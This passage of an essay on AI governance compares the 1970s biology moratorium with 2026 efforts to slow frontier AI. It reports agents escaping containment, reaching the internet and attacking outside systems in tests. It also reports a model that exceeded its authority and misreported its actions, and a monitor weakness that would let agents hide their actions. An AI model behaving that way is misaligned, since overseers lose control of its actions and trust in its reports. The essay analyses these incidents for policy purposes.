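Two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time the companies' leaders signed, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, as did Hinton and Bengio. Researchers who disagreed about a pause could all sign the statement, and it helped make extinction a respectable subject for politicians. It didn't commit the companies to anything, and they went on training larger models.

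In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* went much further. It called for a prohibition on developing AI that would outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks, to last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Hinton and Bengio signed again, and this time so did people from well outside the field, such as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign, and no government adopted the prohibition.

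Because of the first of those conditions, disagreement among researchers would keep the proposed ban in place, whereas under a voluntary pause it lets the work continue. Researchers such as LeCun, who doubt that the danger is real, would help to lift the ban by saying so, but a large worried minority could prevent the consensus needed to lift it. Governments would first have to enact the ban.

The September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues is closer to a research article than a petition. Its 22 authors include Hinton and Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, along with economists, philosophers and policy researchers. They discuss the uncertainty at length and call the evidence on some points mixed. They ask policymakers to find out how far companies have automated AI research, to develop ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion,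 and to prepare society for its effects. To track automation, they suggest that policymakers consider requiring companies to report how much of their research is done by AI systems, how fast progress is and what goes wrong.

This is more specific than most of the earlier AI statements. Senior people at two competing developers put their names to it, and a government could act on it without first deciding who is right about extinction. However, the reporting alone would not halt anything.

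### Berg's request and the AI requests

The biologists of 1974 defined the work they wanted to stop by laboratory procedure, so a researcher could usually tell whether her plan joined animal virus DNA to a plasmid. An AI developer can't be sure whether a model will be more powerful than GPT-4 until it has trained and tested the model, and the signatories of 2023 didn't specify how to measure power. They could have set a limit on the amount of computation used in training, which a company knows in advance. A ban on superintelligence is even harder to apply because researchers disagree about which of today's projects would lead to it, and LeCun would say that the leading ones won't.

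The signatories' control over the work differed even more. Paul Berg, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and several others who signed in 1974 ran laboratories that were doing or planning the research in question, so they could do their own part immediately by changing their plans. Most of the academics who signed the pause letter had no frontier training run to cancel. Altman did, but the statement he signed two months later contained no call to cancel training runs. Pachocki and Clark have influence inside their companies, but executives and boards decide on the largest training runs.

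AI is also a much bigger field. The 1975 conference had 155 participants, and many already knew each other. AI Impacts had to write to almost 20,000 addresses to reach researchers who had published at six venues in one year. In a field of that size, few researchers know most of the others, and someone who ignores a letter will still find many colleagues who think the letter was silly.

### Whose agreement biology needed

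Biologists never had a consensus either, and some of the most eminent voted against the Asilomar statement. Their disagreements did not end the pause early, because it depended only on the biologists who could clone DNA, and they postponed the experiments whether or not they liked the terms.

Restraint required nearly complete agreement among the scientists who could do the work. In the germline case, almost every scientist who had spoken publicly by 2018 opposed starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo at that time, which was far closer to consensus than anything in 1974. He Jiankui disagreed, and he had the skills and money to go ahead despite his colleagues' opposition.

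Restraint in frontier AI depends on agreement among a fairly small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China. There may well be fewer of them than there were laboratories able to join pieces of DNA in 1974. Surveyed researchers are split, with a third wanting faster progress and a third wanting slower, but most of those who want it faster could not train a frontier model themselves, and those who want it slower have no power to stop one from being trained. The field's size and its arguments about extinction are therefore less of an obstacle than they look. In September 2026 the heads of several American developers said they favoured slowing down, even though researchers were as divided as ever.

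Division weakens AI researchers because they mostly don't control the work. They have to persuade the people who do, or else a government, and a politician who hears eminent scientists contradict each other has a good excuse to wait. Berg's group could stop its own experiments before convincing anyone outside biology, so AI researchers need more agreement than the biologists had to achieve the same thing. In 2025, after many people found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing, David Sacks, then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, declared that the predictions of doom had been wrong, as Lovely reports, and he easily found scientists who agreed with him.

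## Have AI companies and their employees built a substitute?

In 1971 Paul Berg postponed an experiment he had the power to carry out. In AI, managers and senior researchers at the frontier developers have comparable power, and in 2026 some of them stopped work. OpenAI twice halted the training of its newest models and shelved a model it had planned to release. Anthropic paused some of its training and outside testing. Both companies already had written rules about when to hold back, but most of these halts did not result from those rules.

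### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards, or for a halt. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic wrote the first one in September 2023 and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. Anthropic (2026) describes the basic idea as an "if-then" commitment. If a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company must have certain safeguards in place. A company can agree to this years before it has such a model, when the promise requires very little of it.

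OpenAI followed these steps with its model GPT-6 Astra. Its Preparedness Framework sets a "Critical" level for hacking ability. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Under the framework, this doubt was enough to require the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

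OpenAI then tested the model further, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. It might have seen those flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws. In assessments led by human experts, it broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the host computer.

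By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was at the Critical level. The company had trained the model to refuse more requests for help with hacking, added monitoring that could stop suspicious activity, and limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It judged that these safeguards reduced the risk enough for release.

OpenAI's own staff chose most of the tests, interpreted the results and decided that the safeguards were good enough. A biologist in 1977 could not have certified her own weakened strain of *E. coli*. Who does the testing matters because testers can disagree. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one most likely to do what people intended. In one of its tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs and Astra never did. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*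 reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found Astra more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks in its simulations. The choice of test can therefore reverse the ranking of two models. The institute had switched off some of OpenAI's safeguards, so its result does not show that the released product was dangerous.

### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

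Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain the best-known promise of this kind. Its original version, which PC Gamer quotes, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures fell behind. The promise always had an exception. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival close to causing a global catastrophe. From the second version onwards, it could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection. The exception was in a footnote, and many people took the promise to be binding.

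On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy. The new one separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its existing protections against people who want to make chemical or biological weapons. It now recommends the more demanding measures to the industry, including security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, but says it cannot promise to follow them alone.

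An appendix lists the situations in which Anthropic still commits itself to delay. In the version that took effect in July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), there are two:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
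- **Everyone is careful.** If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at this level can make such an argument, it will delay as needed to match their precautions.

Both commitments apply only to "highly capable" models. In AI research, that means a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that had helped to roughly double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic had such a model and a careless competitor was three months behind, neither commitment would clearly require it to wait. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it was free to pause whenever it thought fit, and in the July version it says that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. But a company would be most tempted to carry on when a careless competitor was close behind, and the old promise, without its footnote, would have covered that situation.

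A company that saw the race as an assurance problem would behave this way. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the other game theory model in its headline but describes much the same difficulty, that no single company thinks it can risk slowing down alone.

Anthropic also gave practical reasons for the change. Its models had begun to pass most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove the risk was high. Laboratory trials with human participants took so long that more powerful models were available before the results came in. Some of the security measures it had in mind might be impossible for any company without government help. Williams and Freund add that the old rule gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because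 doing so would be expensive.

Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first and then warmed to it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. Others were angrier. The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word, and that some had stopped believing any developer's safety commitments. Anthropic did not remove any safeguard it was already using. But a company that can rewrite its rule before the rule becomes hard to follow has not bound itself, and the critics are right that this lowers the value of every similar promise.

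OpenAI, too, has begun rewriting its rules, the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). NIH also revised its guidelines repeatedly, usually loosening them, but a committee debated the changes in public. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors and has no financial stake in it.

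### The halts of 2026

The halts came after AI agents escaped their restrictions and reached outside computer systems, or after tests cast doubt on whether a new model was safe to develop or release.

| Halt | Trigger | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | A break-in by its agents, and Astra's possible Critical rating | Reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August |
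| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Break-ins by its models during testing | Outside cybersecurity tests and some higher-risk training | Several weeks for the training |
| OpenAI, September | An agent in training reached the internet | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| OpenAI, reported 28 September | Poor results in internal safety tests | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Open-ended |

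Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, rewarding it for succeeding at a task. OpenAI had reason to pause this training first, because it is when a model is most likely to be running programs and using tools. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that stronger security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covered. OpenAI also said that this first pause did not stop all of its research.

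The September pause was broader. OpenAI stopped the training run in which the incident occurred, then decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. Inference means running a trained model. OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved. In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), it said it would restart the rest "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and it expected to have to pause again.

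Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its own research systems to test whether it was ready. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the internet, and the company fixed them. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed 11 days after the pause began. Anthropic's training pause has also ended, though it is less clear when its outside testing resumed.

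Managers at the two companies decided when to stop and restart. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily" informed the administration about delaying Astra. But the government forced other delays in 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to release GPT-5.6 in restricted stages after officials raised concerns about its capabilities.

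The frameworks only partly explain these slowdowns and pauses. Astra's slowdown followed the planned route from test to threshold to safeguard. The September pause followed an accident, and the August pause did too, in part. Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for hacking, although the company's summer halts were largely about hacking. The companies went beyond their written rules here, which is to their credit, but an outsider could not have used those rules to predict when a halt would come.

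According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, OpenAI shelved the model because it sometimes exceeded its authority and misreported what it had done, and Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Commercial interest probably contributed to the decision, since customers would not want such a product either. Even so, OpenAI gave up a planned launch just before its annual developer conference, and a less cautious company might have released the model with a warning.

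These pauses were far shorter than the biologists' seven months, although the September one covered a larger share of the laboratory's work. OpenAI paused to repair its own systems, a narrower purpose than that of Berg's group, which wanted time for the whole field to discuss a risk.

### What employees can withhold

Frontier AI developers do not need grants, but they do need staff, which gives employees leverage. Employees won their first well-known victory at Google in 2018. The company was helping the US Defense Department analyse drone footage with AI as part of Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a letter of protest, and some resigned. Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and soon afterwards published principles promising not to develop AI for weapons.

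Haydn Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, reviewed six years of such campaigns and gave two main reasons for their successes. AI researchers shared a fairly coherent culture, so they could agree on what to object to. They also had unusual bargaining power, because companies wanted to hire more of them than they could find. An engineer who resigned over Maven could expect to find another job within weeks, sooner than Google could replace her. This bargaining power is the closest thing in AI to the biologists' power over one another, since staff can withhold work that the company cannot easily get from others.

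Maven also shows the limits of employees' power. Google's staff changed what the company did for some years, but the Defense Department continued the programme with other contractors, and in 2025 Google dropped its promise about weapons.

In November 2023, OpenAI staff used the same power for nearly the opposite purpose. The board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

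OpenAI's board existed partly so that people without a financial interest could overrule the company's managers. The employees defeated it in less than a week. They acted partly because the board had explained itself badly and many of them trusted Altman, but they also held shares, and the crisis endangered a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. An AI researcher who supports a long halt may be risking most of her savings, whereas a molecular biologist who supported the 1974 moratorium might have lost a few months' work.

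The largest staff appeal so far was the letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for deliberately setting the pace of automated AI development. They worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers. The letter had 1,134 signatories when it was published, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324. They included Dario Amodei and his Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

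The letter's signatories argued that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of AI development across the industry, and that somebody should build them. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down, and Fortune called the letter's language careful and slightly vague. Altman said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, so leading figures at two of the companies it concerned backed the appeal.

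That support makes the letter harder to interpret as a use of staff power. Google's employees in 2018 opposed their managers and demanded something the managers could do at once, whereas in 2026 the managers signed too, and they all asked a government to act. Nobody threatened to resign. The signatories may well be right that one company's halt would achieve little, but unlike Berg's group, they did not start by halting their own work.

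Staff may also be losing the scarcity that Belfield thought gave them power. AI systems already write most of the code that Anthropic approves. For now this could make the remaining experts more important, because a researcher who directs many AI agents is harder to replace than one who writes code by hand. The effect would reverse if the agents could do the whole job. A model would qualify for Anthropic's "highly capable" class if, among other possible triggers, it could replace the company's entire research staff. A threat by researchers to walk out would then have lost most of its force, at the point when the company's policy calls for the greatest caution.

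Employees who can no longer stop the work could still warn the public, a regulator or a journalist. Anthropic promises to show its full risk reports to at least 200 employees, to let staff report breaches anonymously, and not to use employment contracts to stop people from raising safety concerns. This safeguard depends on the company keeping those promises and on somebody outside being able to act.

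### Can rivals agree to slow down?

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 as a body for discussing safety, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Members share testing research and information about threats, and the forum has helped them write safety frameworks that are easier to compare. It does not license training runs and cannot make a member stop one.

Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September 2026 that called for a slowdown. He proposed that developers let independent evaluators work inside their companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed itself to letting evaluators in regardless of what others did, and the news agency ANI reported that Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. This is a small working example of restraint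 by mutual assurance, since Anthropic's main rival followed it within days. But letting evaluators in is an easier commitment to make than stopping development, which neither company promised to do.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had already delayed its own model, Muse, over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. His argument is reasonable if companies can be trusted to notice their own problems, but it does not address Amodei's worry that a company will see the danger and carry on because it expects a rival to do the same.

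On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. They agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. The accord is voluntary and no court could enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". Meta's signature still matters, because the company's head had seen no need for a common slowdown. An auditor might also find problems that managers had missed. The accord sets no limit on what anyone may train, and days earlier Trump had said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

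Competition law makes a stronger agreement risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If several developers agreed not to release better models for six months, their customers would have to wait for products they could otherwise have had sooner, and a court might treat the companies like a cartel. Good intentions might not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap work would endanger the public, but the court replied in effect that only Congress could decide that competition was too dangerous.

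An even closer precedent is the Justice Department's 1969 lawsuit against the leading American carmakers for agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls, which the companies settled. A judge might well view an AI pause differently, because it would delay a hazard rather than a safety improvement, but a company's lawyers would hesitate to rely on that.

The law allows a good deal of cooperation short of a joint halt. Competitors may generally write safety standards together if the process is fair and they remain free to compete. They may jointly ask the government for regulation, as the signatories of the July letter did. They can also ask the Justice Department for its view of a plan before carrying it out. Any developer may stop on its own, and may announce in advance what it will do if its rivals take certain precautions. Anthropic's appendix takes this second approach,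 under which one company can match another without a contract.

### Who can check, and who is bound

AI companies could be easier to check than biologists were. Nobody inspected laboratories during the moratorium of 1974, and a forbidden experiment could have fitted on one bench. A frontier training run uses a large data centre and leaves detailed computer records. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, examined OpenAI's internal systems in 2026 and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

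Their access depended on OpenAI's consent. Anthropic also chooses its outside reviewers, though the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. The reviewers may publish their criticisms but cannot block a model's release. NIH's committee had more authority over university biologists and did not need their consent to review their work.

Outsiders can also learn a good deal from what companies disclose about their own mistakes. In August OpenAI said that after a serious alert, staff should stop the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. In the September incident, Mint reports, the monitors raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. If that alert was serious under the rule, OpenAI took far longer than it allowed. Nobody outside the company had the power to require an explanation or impose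 a penalty.

A developer that breaks or abandons its framework can lose the trust of its staff, customers and regulators, but so far this has been a light punishment. Martin Cline lost research funds and his standing when he ignored the NIH guidelines. Anthropic withdrew its best-known safety promise in February 2026 and has since raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Investors may have agreed with its reasons, and a company that caused a disaster would surely suffer more. But a grant committee can withhold funds from a researcher who breaks the rules before any disaster happens.

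The companies' restraint also spreads less easily to others. The Berg letter reached people who had never met its authors, and Roy Curtiss stopped his experiments in Alabama within weeks of reading it. When OpenAI stopped training in September, it did not ask other developers to join it, and none is known to have stopped in response.

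## Does lacking biology's mechanism mean AI cannot be restrained?

Developers that continued training while OpenAI paused in September 2026 broke no rule, because nobody had made one. The weak conclusion of the argument about AI is that scientists could not enforce such a rule by themselves, and the record of AI conferences, funders and open letters largely supports it. The strong conclusion is that nobody could enforce one. This follows from the weak conclusion only if a field cannot be restrained without self-governance.

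Biology's history suggests that AI could be restrained without biology's mechanism. In Britain, a statutory regulator did much of what NIH did in the United States, and national laws have helped keep edited embryos out of the clinic. But those laws mostly restrained academics, or techniques that nobody could yet sell. A harder test is a rich industry that was eager to sell its products and had never governed itself as a science.

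### Approval before sale

The drug industry is such a case. In 1937 an American company sold an antibacterial medicine dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent. It had not tested the mixture for safety, and the law did not require it to. More than 100 people died. The following year Congress required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before they sold it. In 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress also required evidence that a drug worked.

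A company now starts by testing a drug in the laboratory and on animals. Before giving it to people, the company must send the FDA the results and a trial plan, then wait 30 days, during which the agency can block the trial. Human testing usually has three phases. The first involves a few dozen people and looks mainly for dangerous effects. The second tries the drug on a larger group of patients, and the third compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment, often in thousands of people. The FDA's own doctors, chemists and statisticians then examine the data. The company may not sell the drug until the agency approves it, and the agency can withdraw approval later.

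Drug approval works because the company has to prove its case. The FDA does not need to show that a drug is dangerous, and the company loses sales until the evidence is complete. Because the agency controls access to the market, it has the kind of power over a drug company that a grant committee had over a biologist in 1977. The system doesn't depend on pharmacologists shunning colleagues who break the rules, although the agency still needs scientists on its staff.

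Licensing has drawbacks. Grace (2022) points out in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that the FDA banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacteria killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She uses the example to show that societies often slow down very valuable technologies for the sake of safety. The ban also suggests that regulators can be too cautious, since few people blame them when a vaccine never becomes available.

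Drug licensing would not transfer neatly to AI. A drug can't hurt patients until somebody gives it to them, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. A licence required only for sale would have come too late, so an AI regulator would need something like the FDA's power to block a trial. It would also need better tests. Drug trials count deaths, side effects and recoveries, but researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a model will escape its developer's control. A developer could also avoid needing a sales licence by using a powerful model only for its own research. Licensing AI would probably not be easy, but the drug industry shows that outsiders can restrain companies that would not have restrained themselves.

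### A few companies and their chips

AI may even be easier to police than biology in one respect. Frontier training depends on large data centres and a few chip suppliers, so inspectors would have far fewer places to visit than biology inspectors would have had in the late 1970s, when many laboratories could join pieces of DNA.

Lawmakers can also decide which developers a law covers by how much computation they use to train a model. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would cover only developers that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Few companies can afford that much computation. The threshold will need revising, because better methods let developers build more capable models with less computation.

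American officials already decide who may buy the most advanced chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, though none had been shipped. In November the department issued a rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies abroad to verify where its chips were. These controls are meant to hold back China, but a government could use much the same ones to limit AI training everywhere.

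Export controls also show the weaknesses of such a system. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer, was accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Commerce Department agents investigated it for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department said it had followed proper procedure, and in November it put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist. Lau and colleagues also report that the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive. An AI regulator would have few companies to oversee, but they would include some of the richest in the world.

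### Governments that want AI sooner

The White House has helped companies resist regulation. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, but not to slow down. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the administration wrote to the state senate's majority leader in February that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the senate after passing a House committee without dissent. An executive order of December 2025 had already directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

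Industry and the White House do not always win. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although a technology trade group had asked him to veto it. Fiefia won a seat in the state senate. He plans to reintroduce his proposal, according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

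Rivalry with China gives the federal government its own reason to resist limits on AI. President Trump, who ruled out "putting on brakes" in September, was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But at their White House summit that month, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Berkowitz reported that the two governments would also begin formal talks by November, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

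Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the alert channel was working yet. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, and Bessent said in an interview that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that he also said in the interview that Washington would restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

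None of this limits which AI models companies in either country may train. But the talks suggest that hostility between the two governments does not rule out all cooperation. Sharing test methods and news of accidents could also help each government judge whether the other was keeping a later, stricter agreement. For now, Trump wants to manage some of the risks of AI without slowing its development.

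American policy may also change. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and in an NBC exit poll more than half of voters said AI and data centres were a major factor in their choice. Voters angry about a data centre near their homes may care little about frontier models, but their votes could still help elect people willing to regulate them.

### What the binding rules can stop

The European Union has the strongest powers over frontier developers. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models and places extra duties on developers of the most capable ones. These developers must tell the European Commission when they know they are developing such a model, and must assess and reduce its risks. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026.

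*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the office's enforcement steps. The office can first demand documents. If they are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a breach or a serious risk to society at large, it can require the developer to fix the problem, restrict sales of the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, the maximum would exceed €9 billion. A developer that merely refuses to hand over information risks a fine of up to 1% or €7.5 million.

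The Commission can keep a model off a very large market, but it has no general power to forbid a training run. Even its power over testing is in dispute. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that, after the attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, the AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent them formal requests. Lawyers objected that the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's reply that the rules do not apply during testing but begin to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. On that reading, the Commission has no authority over a model in testing until containment has failed.

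The office has moved cautiously so far. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that it sent the two companies more questions on 6 November. In the same article, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that requests for information always came first and that investigations were possible. That is a reasonable order for a new regulator. But the office's team for the most capable models is small, and Christoph cites a report recommending at least 160 staff by 2030. An open letter whose supporters include Stuart Russell asks EU leaders to go as far as fines and removal from the market where necessary, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). It also asks for the means to verify what developers claim, because the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations.

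Since 2 December, European law has banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Such systems are easier to ban than frontier models, because hardly anyone defends them and no government thinks it needs them.

American state laws require less. California's, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new model when they release it, and tell the state about serious incidents, usually within 15 days. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The version that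 New York's legislature first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law dropped this ban. Illinois has passed similar legislation. These laws rely on disclosure, outside scrutiny and fines, and do not require developers to get permission before training a model.

| | Before testing | Before sale | After sale |
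|---|---|---|---|
| US drug law | The FDA can block a human trial | The FDA must approve the drug | The FDA can withdraw approval |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Developers notify the Commission but need no permission | Developers assess and reduce risks; no approval | The Commission can fine the developer or order the model off the market |
| California's frontier law | Developers publish a safety framework | Developers publish a report on the model | Developers report serious incidents; the state can seek fines |

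Congress could override the state laws or strengthen them. The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline of a new version that would leave stricter state laws in force. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants further measures, including government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

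### Would a slowdown survive the race?

Grace doubts the common view that AI is an arms race. In her simplest model, building weapons costs a country one unit, and a country that builds alone takes ten units from its rival. Each country therefore does better by building, whatever the other does. She then supposes that if anyone builds AI, there is a 50% chance of destroying everything, which would cost each side ten units. A country that builds alone now expects to lose one unit, while neither country loses anything if both abstain. But if its rival builds, a country expects to lose ten units by abstaining and only six by building. Each country does best by copying the other, so this is an assurance problem, not a prisoner's dilemma.

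Grace admits that she made up the numbers, and her result depends heavily on them. With her payoffs, building alone stops being worthwhile only when the chance of destruction exceeds 45%. The median researcher surveyed in December 2024 put that chance at 10%. But the model treats destroying everything as no worse than losing to a rival. If a government considered it ten times worse, the threshold would fall to about 8%, below the median researcher's estimate. A government that thought the risk was 1% would still race, so scientific evidence about the danger could determine which game the two countries are playing.

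*Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay by AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, makes the historical case that technologies can be restrained. The United States never built the bomb physicist Edward Teller proposed, which would have had 670,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered ended without a weapon. Maas has gathered about 160 possible cases of delayed or abandoned technologies, though he says many need further study. His best point is that people forget the dangerous machines nobody built, so they underestimate how often restraint succeeds.

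Some of his cases are weak. He attributes the early decline of electric cars to the masculine image of petrol engines, but poor batteries probably had more to do with it. He concedes that AI lacks several features that made past projects easier to abandon: they were far from earning money, controlled by one institution, or disliked by the public. AI companies already sell each stage of their work.

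Opponents of a slowdown also have a serious argument. The blogger Scott Alexander, as Grace summarises him, warned that campaigners would mostly slow down the United States and its most careful companies, so less careful developers would reach the most powerful systems first. This argument can hold even if restraint is possible, as long as the people who listen to warnings are the ones the world would rather have in front. Companies use a cruder version of it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's warning about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

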